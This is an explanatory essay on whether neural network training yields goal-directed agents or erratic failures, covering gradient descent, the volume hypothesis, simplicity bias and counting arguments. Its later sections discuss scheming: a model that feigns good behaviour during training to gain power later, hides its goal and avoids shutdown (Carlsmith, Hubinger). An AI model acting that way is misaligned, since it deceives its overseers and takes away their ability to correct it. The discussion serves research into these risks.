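# What training large neural networks typically produces: coherent agents or incoherent failure

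## What is being asked, and what "coherent" can mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs come close to a target. The large language models behind today's chatbots and AI agents are all made this way. Since programmers don't specify what such a model should do in each case, no one can tell just by reading its numbers what kind of system it has become.

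Some researchers expect training to produce agents that pursue goals competently, perhaps including goals that their developers never intended. Others expect it to produce erratic failures that serve no goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) took up this second view in *The Hot Mess of AI* from a 2023 essay by one of them. Part of the trouble is that people on both sides make claims about what "most" networks are like and whether they are "coherent", and each word has several meanings.

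### How training works

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. The weights are adjustable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes them as the strengths of the connections between neurons. A configuration is one setting of all the weights.

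A configuration fixes how the network responds to any input. A language model responds with a list of probabilities for the next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same configuration can therefore give different answers to the same question.

Training needs a number to push down. This is the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the targets. For a language model it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really came next: a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss by shifting every weight a little at each step:

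new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. When developers estimate the slope from small random batches of examples, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose a program must decide whether a car should go. Its input x is 1 when the traffic light is green and 0 when it is red, and its input z is 1 when the car ahead is moving and 0 when it is not. The output is a·x + b·z, where a and b are the weights, and the right answer is 1 for go and 0 for stop. In the training data, the light and the car ahead always agree. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0, which is correct. When both are 1, the output is a + b and should be 1, so the loss (here the squared error) is (a + b − 1)². Its slope with respect to either weight is 2(a + b − 1). If both weights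 start at 0 and the step size is 0.1, they reach 0.2 after the first step, 0.32 after the second and about 0.497 after the tenth. They settle at 0.5 each, with a loss of practically zero.

Developers of large models do the same with billions of weights, in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then refines the result, partly with more examples of the desired kind and partly with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model acts, its results are scored, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. The score may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. In pretraining, the model's guess can't change the next word, which is already fixed in the text, whereas in RL the score depends on the effects of the model's own actions, so there is at least something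 a goal could be about.

### What could come out

The possible outcomes depend on what counts as having a goal. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021, for the research group AI Impacts) describes goal-directed systems as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". In practice, such a system changes its actions when the route to the outcome changes. A satellite navigator and a printed sheet of directions can both bring a driver to the same door on an ordinary day, but only the navigator can find another route when a road is closed.

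Training could end in any of these:

- An incompetent system. The loss stays high, or the skill disappears as soon as the inputs differ from the training data.
- A competent system with no goals of its own. A pure text predictor can continue a chess commentary or a villain's monologue equally well, and there is no result in the world towards which it steers.
- A competent but erratic system, which mostly does the task and otherwise goes wrong in scattered ways.
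- A system that competently pursues the goal its developers intended.
- A system that competently pursues some other goal.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, distinguish two routes to an unintended goal. In goal misspecification, the developers stated the goal badly, and the system satisfies it as literally stated. In goal misgeneralization, the stated goal was fine and the system behaved well throughout training, but it learned a different goal that called for the same behaviour there. The traffic program is too simple to have goals, but it shows how misgeneralization can happen. With a = 0 and b = 1, it makes no mistakes on the training data, but it will follow the car ahead through a red light.

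The usual question, whether training produces a coherent agent or an incoherent mess, leaves out the text predictor. Because a model can perform reliably without a stable goal, we can't infer a goal from reliability or erratic behavior from the lack of a goal. A predictor can also become an agent more easily than these categories suggest. Bengio and colleagues want developers to deliberately build systems that explain and predict but have no goals and do not act. They concede that a user could turn such a system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve some end, acting on the answer, and feeding back what happened. They also treat agency as a matter of degree, increasing with goal-directedness, intelligence and the range of actions open to the system.

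Which outcome is typical matters because the two pose different dangers. An erratic system in charge of a power station may cause a disaster, but it does not work against the people trying to prevent one, and familiar precautions such as second checks and repeated attempts reduce the danger. A system with a stable wrong goal could persistently oppose its overseers. Being switched off would interfere with almost any goal, so, as Bengio and colleagues argue, such a system has reason to avoid shutdown and, while it is weaker than its overseers, to hide its goal. Repeated attempts do not reduce this danger, because the same goal biases every attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly lists "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" as separate kinds of malfunction.

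### What "most configurations" counts

A claim about most configurations needs a population, and people in this debate use at least three.

One population is all the weights that a random draw could give. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses this population. It is less artificial than it sounds, because developers normally start training from randomly drawn weights. In the traffic example, if a and b are drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, a + b lands within 0.1 of the required 1 in 5% of draws. The other 95% of configurations do not fit the training data, so nobody would use them. Random draws can show which behaviours the network's design favours before any training.

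A second population contains only the weights that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that when a network has more weights than it needs, countless configurations bring the training loss to zero, and only some of these do well on new data. One can sample this population without gradient descent by guess and check, which means drawing weights at random, discarding them if they do not fit, and repeating. If a share p of all draws fits, finding one that fits takes 1/p draws on average, which is 20 in the traffic example but far too many to be practical for a large network.

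The volume hypothesis is about this second population. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) states it as the claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more volume than those that do not. In the traffic program, only a tenth of the configurations that fit to within 0.1 have *a* at 0.9 or above and so go by the light. If the program will be used on roads where the light and the car ahead disagree, the hypothesis fails badly. If they always agree there too, every configuration that fits does well and the hypothesis is trivially true. Pakman and colleagues make the general point that generalizing well depends on what comes after training as well as on the training data.

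There are also the networks that real training produces. Gradient descent from a = b = 0 always ends at a = b = 0.5. When the light is green and the car ahead is stationary, that program outputs 0.5, which is neither go nor stop. The slope is the same for both weights, so the difference between them never changes, and the starting point determines the ending point. Training that starts at a = 0.5 and b = −0.5 ends at a = 1 and b = 0, a program that follows the traffic light perfectly. A real pipeline involves many more such choices: the data, the order of the stages, and what earns a high score in RL. People also select which networks to release. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so the networks that reach the public are a filtered sample.

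In the two-weight example, 95% of random configurations fail at the task, a tenth of the configurations that fit rely on the light, and gradient descent from zero never produces one that does. This doesn't establish anything about networks with billions of weights, but it does show that a claim about random configurations, those that fit, or those that training produces needs further argument before it can be applied to another of these groups. Some researchers think such inferences are nearly safe in practice. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the design of the network makes simple functions abundant, and gradient descent only lowers the loss, choosing among low-loss regions with little bias. We can infer a good deal about what training produces from which configurations fit if this account is right, but much less if gradient descent has strong biases of its own.

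### Four senses of "coherent"

The narrowest sense concerns errors, and whether they repeat from run to run. Put the same question to a system many times and compare its answers with the right one. The gap between the average answer and the right answer is the bias, and the spread of the answers around their own average is the variance. With squared errors the two add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

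Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is variance. Say the right answer is 10. A program that always prints 13 has a bias of 3, no variance and a mean squared error of 9, so its error-incoherence is 0. One that prints 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias, a variance of 4 and a mean squared error of 4, so its error-incoherence is 1. The first program is more coherent by this measure, even though its error is larger. A critical essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a broken model which always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the criticized paper, agrees that it would. This follows from the definition, which covers what kind of errors a system makes, but not how many it makes or whether anything like a goal lies behind them.

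Economists and decision theorists use the word differently, for choices that fit a single stable ranking of outcomes. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions has no such ranking, and will pay a penny for each swap until they end up with the pizza they started with. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory also requires that the choices look as if the chooser had put a number on every outcome, weighted the numbers by probability and picked the option with the highest total. This is preference coherence, and it need not lead to action. A program that answers questionnaires from a fixed ranked list has perfect preference coherence but does nothing to bring about the items at the top. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) separates preference coherence from goal-directedness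 for the same reason. It argues that incoherent preferences leave an entity open to losing things it values, but that it does not follow that advanced AI must be coherent or goal-directed.

Engineers who build AI agents often use "coherent" to mean that a system has staying power, the ability to remain competent throughout a long task. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists "temporal coherence" among the attributes of such agents, defining it as the capacity to keep functioning consistently over time by drawing on memory and awareness of one's current state. Staying power is usually measured by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A program that calculates the digits of pi for three months without an error has staying power but no goals. A small robot that can find its charger from any room has a goal,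 but it lacks staying power if its software crashes after ten minutes.

The kind of coherence most people worry about is the pursuit of one goal across different situations, including situations unlike those in training. This adds stability to goal-directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a catalogue of definitions, describes a test that scores whether a system keeps a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous and when someone tries to talk it into a different one. The same test has a separate score called "coherence" for whether the system's reasoning is rational and internally consistent. This is a fifth sense of the word, and a system could score well on it without having a goal.

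A chess engine that varies its play and always wins shows how much these senses of "coherent" can differ. Its varied moves all serve the same goal, and when the opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. Whether its behaviour repeats depends on what the tester records. The moves look scattered when compared with a fixed list of correct ones, but if the tester records only results, there are no errors to classify. The engine's goal is also limited to chess, so even perfect pursuit of winning is not evidence of what it would do anywhere else.

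## What most settings of the weights compute

A language model with randomly drawn weights produces gibberish, and redrawing the weights will not help. Scherlis and Belrose studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They estimated that drawing from the distribution that supplied its starting weights would produce the trained model, or one that behaves almost identically, about once in 10^(3.6×10^8) draws, which is a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

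Most settings of the weights, then, compute nothing useful. The more important questions are what the settings that fit the training data are like, and whether gradient descent finds typical ones among them. Experiments on these questions measure competence, meaning how often a network is right about inputs outside its training data, but not coherence in any of the four senses.

### The odds of drawing a trained model

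The weights of a network are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The points around a trained network that give nearly the same behavior form a region, and Scherlis and Belrose call the size of this region the local volume. They measure it as the probability that randomly initialized weights fall in the region.

An altered network counts as nearly the same as the original if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is below a cutoff. For a language model, this divergence is the average extra loss the altered network would have on text written by the original. The cutoff for Pythia was 0.01, roughly the extra loss from giving the right word a probability of 0.495 when the original gives it 0.5. The region includes only points that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line without crossing the cutoff, so it leaves out equally good models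 elsewhere. For example, swapping two neurons with all their connections gives a different point but exactly the same model. The chance of drawing some competent language model is therefore higher than the published figure, by an unknown factor.

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick a random direction, move the weights that way and search for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In n dimensions,

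volume = constant × average of rⁿ over all directions

and here n is about 31 million. If one direction extends 1% further than another, its rⁿ is larger by a factor of more than 10^130,000. The average depends almost entirely on the very longest directions, and a sample of a thousand will almost certainly miss them.

A made-up region with 1,000 dimensions shows how large the error can be. The region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the rest. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, so rⁿ should average 10^1000. But a random direction has about half of its squared length along the short axes, so the boundary in that direction is only about 1.4 units from the center. Nearly every sample therefore gives an rⁿ of about 10^150, which is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude.

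Since taking more samples barely helps, Scherlis and Belrose sample long directions more often and then correct for having done so. To find these directions, they use the running record that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps of how large each weight's slopes have been. A weight with small slopes can usually move a long way without much effect. This method gives larger estimates. The chance of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most one in 10^m, so serious overestimates are very unlikely and larger estimates are more accurate. The figure for Pythia is in effect a lower bound on the true probability, and Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close it is.

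This probability estimate may be far off. In data compression terms, an outcome with odds of one in 10^(3.6×10^8) takes about 1.2 billion bits to describe, whereas storing 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes only about a billion. Either the estimate is too low or training moves the weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces, and probably both are true.

Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights twice, once normally and once with an extra term in the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both versions fitted the ordinary training images. The "poisoned" version did worse on new images and ended with the smaller local volume, as expected if networks that generalize badly are rarer. For much of training, though, it had the larger volume, and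 it dropped below the normal version only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Local volume generally shrinks as a network learns, so a large volume may mean only that the network has not learned much yet.

### Why simple functions are common

Networks with random weights are useless, but their outputs still have patterns. The explanation depends on the difference between a network's weights and the function it computes, which for a finite set of inputs is the full table of its outputs. Many settings of the weights produce the same table, and some tables have far more settings that produce them than others.

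The traffic program illustrates this too if it has a third weight, c, and outputs "go" whenever a·x + b·z + c is above zero. The light and the car ahead can combine in four ways, so there are 16 possible tables. Two of them, "always go" and "never go", ignore both signals. Picking a table at random would give one of these two 12.5% of the time, but drawing the three weights uniformly from between −1 and 1 gives one of them 54% of the time. The table "go only if the light is green and the car ahead is moving" comes up in 2% of draws. No choice of the three weights produces "go if exactly one of the two signals is favourable".

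Larger networks can compute any table on a small set of inputs, but they remain lopsided. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2018 that the probability of drawing a function f has an upper limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of the table, measured by its compressed size, and a and b are constants. A table of all zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a patternless one does not compress at all. Simplicity bias is the tendency of most weight settings to compute functions whose tables compress well.

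Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, examined the bias toward simple tables in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs make 128 situations and 2^128 (about 3×10^38) possible tables. The number of tables with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a table picked at random is almost certain to be complicated. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and found that the bias almost exactly cancels this growth. Each simple table is so much more likely than each complicated one that all levels of complexity come up about equally often.

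To test whether the bias helps explain why trained networks do well, the researchers weakened it by widening the spread of starting weights in a network with tanh neurons. They trained one network with a spread of 1 and another with a spread of 8 until each gave the right answer for 64 of the 128 situations, then tested both on the other 64. About 2×10^19 tables fit the training half, and a learner that picked among those at random would do no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, the network with a spread of 1 did well. The other did much worse, although its simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one. That bias was too weak to offset the number of complicated functions, and gradient descent could not make up for it. When the target was very complicated, both networks did badly.

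Mingard and colleagues describe the problem with a weakly biased network as variance, because it can fit the same data with many different functions, and which one it learns depends on where training starts. This variance is between separately trained networks, and does not imply that any one of them would answer the same question differently on repeated attempts.

How simple a random network tends to be also depends on its design. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues argue that each architecture favours a particular level of complexity, even when its weights are random. This level is low for many common designs. Mingard and colleagues found that the spread of the weights hardly affected the bias towards simplicity in networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which passes positive sums on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The bias depends on building networks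 in the usual ways, and a designer could remove it by accident.

In the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict the results of training from random draws alone. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the best functions there would fit the training examples. These predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 SGD runs, for different targets and amounts of data. On photographs and handwritten digits, networks with a wider spread of starting weights again did worse, but these networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues allow that gradient descent may have helpful biases of its own, and they attribute much of the recent progress in large models to biases that go well beyond simplicity.

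### Guess and check

Guess and check, which means drawing weights at random until some fit the training data, relies only on simplicity bias. It is slow, but it can work with surprisingly little data.

Suppose that a random draw computes exactly the right function with probability p = 2^−20. Someone who keeps drawing will need about 1/p draws, or a little over a million, to come across it. The danger is that a wrong function turns up earlier and happens to fit the training examples. A function that is wrong about 10% of inputs gets through one example with probability 0.9, and through m independent examples with probability 0.9^m, which is less than e^(−0.1m). Over a million draws, the expected number of functions at least this bad that get through is at most e^(−0.1m)/p. Keeping this number to 0.05 requires

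m = (ln(1/p) + ln 20) / 0.1 = (13.9 + 3.0) / 0.1, or about 170 examples.

The formula uses ln(1/p), which is about 14 here, and does not include the number of weights. If p were 2^−40, the search would take about a trillion draws, but about 310 examples would be enough. Pakman and colleagues credit this reasoning to two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

This largely explains why networks with far more weights than training examples do not simply memorize the examples. Additional weights do harm only if they make the right function rarer among random draws of the weights. Mingard and colleagues saw something similar when they capped the complexity of the functions a network could learn. Once the cap was high enough to include the target function, raising it further made little difference to the error of the strongly biased network, while the error of a learner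 choosing at random among the permitted functions kept growing.

### Does gradient descent find typical solutions?

Gradient descent does not draw at random, and the dispute over the volume hypothesis is about how much that matters. Scherlis and Belrose offer a helpful way to divide up the question. Take two regions of weights that fit the training data equally well, A with good performance on new data and B with bad. Then

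log(odds of A over B) = log(volume of A / volume of B) + log(density in A / density in B)

where density means how often training ends in a region per unit of its volume. If A is 1,000 times as large as B, and training ends in B ten times as often per unit of volume, good outcomes still win by 100 to 1. In its moderate form, the volume hypothesis holds that the volume term outweighs the density term. The strictest form requires the density term to be zero, so that training samples from the fitting weights in exact proportion to volume. Scherlis and Belrose think that this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent moves faster along steep directions than along shallow ones and its endpoints bunch up accordingly. They find it more plausible that training is fair between regions, if not within them.

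The idea grew out of experiments in which the training method seemed to matter little. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020), Huang and colleagues trained an image network with 11 gradient-based methods and 2 others, and every version did far better on new data than a linear model. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested guess and check and other searches that use no gradients. These methods are practical only with few training examples, but in that setting they reached about the same accuracy on new data as SGD. Chiang, Ni and colleagues concluded that the biases of gradient descent are not needed to explain why networks generalize.

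Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. They trained 2,000 small image networks on 16 handwritten zeros and sevens. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, uniform between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new digits and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that are standard, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number does not change which answer such a network favours.

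The large starting weights had hampered SGD. They make the network's outputs large, so once those outputs favor the correct answers, the loss and its slope are both almost zero. If the right answer leads by 1 point, the slope of the usual loss with respect to that lead is about 0.27 in size, but if it leads by 10 points the slope is about 0.00005. Training therefore effectively stops as soon as the network gets every example right, even though a small change to an image could still flip its answer. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check that already fitted the data perfectly. In almost all cases, further training still improved their accuracy on new images, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SGD merely picks a typical solution.

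Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. SGD did better in wider networks (those with more neurons per layer), while guess and check stayed about the same, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either worse or no better. But each task had only two classes, and they could use at most 32 training examples because the compute needed for guess and check rises exponentially with the number of examples.

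Theoretical results also differ between width and depth. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorization, in which a product of several matrices, which act as the layers, has to reproduce a partly known table of numbers. They proved that guess and check generalizes worse as the layers get wider, the first known case in which it is provably inferior to gradient descent, and that it generalizes better as the number of layers grows. The depth result is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image networks. Both can be correct, since the tasks are so different, but it would be rash to extend either finding about depth to a third kind of network.

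### Sampling with more data

To get beyond a few dozen examples, researchers borrowed methods from physics that measure the volume of rare states without waiting for random draws to hit them. Physicists call the logarithm of this volume entropy, so a high-entropy network is one of a very common kind. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied these methods to a small network that had to tell apart points on a spiral. Among the weight settings with no training errors, the most common kind had very high accuracy on new points, and this accuracy rose with the depth of the network.

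Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the approach to four machine-learning tasks in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). At low training loss, the most common networks generally did better on new data than those found by conventional training such as SGD. This result goes further than the volume hypothesis, because it would mean that gradient descent tends to find solutions slightly worse than typical ones. But the advantage was greater in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example it vanished when the network was wide enough.

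Gradient descent can get stuck in poor solutions. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass before it can crystallize. In this account, the training method traps the weights in a solution that does not generalize, even though high-entropy solutions do. The paper also reports a larger high-entropy advantage than earlier tests did. Even when both kinds of network do well on new data, they can differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tested networks on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, while requiring them to memorize additional noisy data. High-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%.

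By 2026 there was good experimental work on both sides. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the negative experiments had used very little data and the positive ones much more, so they set out to test amounts in between. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible configurations. They wanted to know how many configurations, g(A, Q), achieve each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

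Nobody can count these one by one, and random draws would almost never produce a network that fits. The Wang–Landau method gets round this with a random walk that avoids places it has already visited often:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few weights at random (usually three to nine) and work out the new A and Q.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), using the current estimates, or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
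4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, at first about 2.718, which makes a return less likely.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and carry on, until f is almost exactly 1.

Suppose one combination has 1,000 times as many configurations as another. The walk will visit the larger one more often until its estimate is 1,000 times as high, after which the visits even out. The final estimates are therefore in the same proportions as the true numbers. Pakman and colleagues ran several such walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the longest run took 645 hours.

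They could then read off the test accuracy at which perfectly fitting configurations are most numerous. The number of these configurations drops steeply on either side of that accuracy, so guess and check would almost certainly find one with an accuracy close to it. The table gives this accuracy for networks that sort handwritten digits into ten classes (the MNIST dataset), alongside the accuracy after training with SGD and with full gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step.

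| Network | Training images | Typical random fit | SGD | Full gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| Base | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| Base | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Wider | 30 | 30.9% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| Wider | 300 | 68.7% | 83.6% | 84.1% |
| Wider | 600 | 77.1% | 87.3% | 89.0% |

In the base network, SGD's lead shrinks from 27.4 points with 30 images to 6.7 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's bias is essential when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. When there are few examples, many settings of the weights fit them, and these settings vary widely in quality, so a method that finds the better ones has a large advantage. The settings that fit become more alike as examples are added. This would explain why Peleg and Hein, with at most 32 examples, saw a large gap,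 and why Yang and colleagues saw none.

The trend is real but weaker than the base network suggests. In the wider network, SGD still leads by 10.2 points with 600 digits, and by 11.7 points on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with pictures of clothing. Most of the narrowing happens between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, SGD's lead grows slightly in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. Part of the narrowing in the base network reflects weak results from SGD, which varied considerably between runs. Full gradient descent is still 13.5 points ahead there. With 30 images, the typical random fit makes 1.7 times as many mistakes as full gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage of full gradient descent grows.

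Fan, Sandlund and Ko argue in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) that adding data also changes which solutions have a large volume, because it reshapes the loss. A solution that occupies little volume can still generalize well. Pakman and colleagues do not regard volume as a basic explanation of generalization, and they attribute any volume advantage of good solutions to simplicity bias.

Width looks like the hardest problem for the volume hypothesis. Greater width improved SGD and left guess and check unchanged in Peleg and Hein's experiments, made guess and check worse in the proof about matrix factorization, and reduced the high-entropy advantage that Yang and colleagues measured. Pakman and colleagues found that random fits improved slightly with width, but with 600 images SGD improved more. Large language models are very wide and train on enormous amounts of data. Width and data have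 opposite effects, and experiments as small as these can't show which effect would be larger.

### From right answers to goals

The networks in these experiments are small classifiers. Pakman and colleagues stopped at 600 training images and about 152,000 weights, and they stress that their two-valued weights differ from the weights of ordinary networks. Even if their trend continued for many orders of magnitude, it would apply to learning from fixed examples and not to RL, where there is no given dataset for the weights to fit.

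A network can also generalize without having goals. One that recognizes every handwritten digit is not trying to bring anything about. The test images come from the same collection as the training images, and the calculation for guess and check also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones. Such tests cannot distinguish two programs that behave differently only in new conditions, such as the one that follows the light and the one that follows the car ahead.

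The same is true of a system with the intended goal and one whose goal has misgeneralized. Which kind is more common among the networks that fit the training data depends partly on how complicated a function each needs, and we can learn little about that from digit classifiers. Researchers who estimate how likely unintended goals are by counting the possible ones have had to assume an answer.

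## Arguments that count possible goals or possible systems

Counting arguments treat an outcome as likely because many of the possibilities are of that kind. Some researchers count possible goals. A model that behaves well in training could have any of a great many goals, and its developers intended only a few of them, so these researchers infer that an unintended goal is likely. Others count possible systems and infer that, because few of them pursue goals, training will probably produce something less orderly. "Coherent" here means pursuing one goal across different situations. The researchers in this debate try to predict how common coherence will be, without measuring it.

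### Many goals that lead to good behaviour

The case that worries people most is scheming. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the word for a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. This strategy suits almost any long-term goal. For example, a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible over the next thousand years, and which understands that it is in training, does best by giving the answers its developers want until they can no longer change it.

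*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares well-behaved models to people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God, and there is essentially one way to have those values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. There are several possible Luthers, since a person can identify the text to follow in several equivalent ways. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemers, would rather do mathematics but obeys to stay out of hell. A Pascal can care about anything at all, so there are far more possible Pascals than Christs or Luthers.

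Hubinger's talk then restates the count in terms of simplicity. It assumes that every model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for finding good plans, and a goal. All three types need the first two parts, so they differ in how much information it takes to specify the goal. A Christ has to store everything the developers want, and a Luther needs a reliable pointer to it. A Pascal's goal can be as short as "paperclips, in the long run", and its advantage grows as the developers' wishes get more complicated. However, a Pascal is slower, because every time it runs it has to work out again that it should do what the developers want. This version of the argument also assumes that training ends at roughly the same simple solution regardless of the path it takes, which Hubinger thinks is slightly more likely than not.

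Carlsmith uses the example of a model that RL rewards for collecting gold coins in episodes, which are separate attempts with separate scores. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A model that wants what its developers reward must value gold coins in the current episode, which is a fairly specific goal.
2. A model with a misgeneralized goal must value something that almost always goes together with those coins, and a model that wants the reward itself must value exactly that. These goals are specific too.
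3. A schemer can value almost anything that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time.
4. More of the possible high-scoring models are therefore schemers, so, other things equal, training will probably produce one.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely mainly on it. Its last step works only if training is about equally likely to arrive at each of the possible models. Factories routinely build working cars, even though almost no possible arrangement of car parts is a working car. Carlsmith imagines that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps.

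But gradient descent responds only to differences in the loss. A schemer that pretends perfectly gives the same answers in training as an honest model, just as the traffic program that follows the car ahead has the same zero loss as the one that follows the light. Training can favor the honest model only if scheming lowers the training score, for example because the extra reasoning uses up capacity that could have raised it. Carlsmith finds it plausible that scheming does lower the score, and he considers this a key source of hope.

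He does find the hazy counting argument persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The weight he gives a possibility depends on how many goals lead to it, but isn't strictly proportional to that number. For example, a model might also feign good behaviour because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but he doesn't give that possibility substantial weight, because only one odd goal leads to it. He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal".

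Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model somewhat better than humans, trained with roughly the methods usual in 2023 on varied, long, real-world tasks. His estimate assumes that the model is coherently goal-directed and aware of its situation, so it doesn't measure how often training produces goal-directed models.

### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody whose conclusion is that training should produce networks that overfit, meaning that they fit the training examples and fail on new ones. Its premise is that there are more ways to overfit than to generalize, because a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. But trained networks usually do generalize, if imperfectly.

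Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible tables of answers, or about 10^430,100,828. Training on 992 examples fixes 992 entries and leaves about 10^430,096,561 tables that fit perfectly. The share of these tables that get at least half of the other sums right was too small for their software to compute, but logarithms give a rough figure. There are about 2^100,000,000 ways to choose which sums are right, and a random table gets any particular half of them right with probability 19,999^−50,000,000. The product is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Real networks nevertheless learn to add numbers they have not seen.

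Training can also reach bad solutions. Belrose and Pope point to networks that researchers deliberately trained to fail on new data. These networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but got less than 53% of new ones right, where guessing would get 50%. Their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that got 98.5% right.

The essay traces the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should be given equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The estimated probability of scheming then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Listing only "the model schemes" and "the model does not scheme" gives 50%, while listing possible goals gives a figure close to 100%. That second figure changes if paperclips and staples are counted as a single goal, office supplies.

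*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if both endpoints are random points on the circle, 1/2 if the chord crosses a random radius at right angles at a random point, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method treats a different quantity as uniformly random, and "a random chord" does not specify which.

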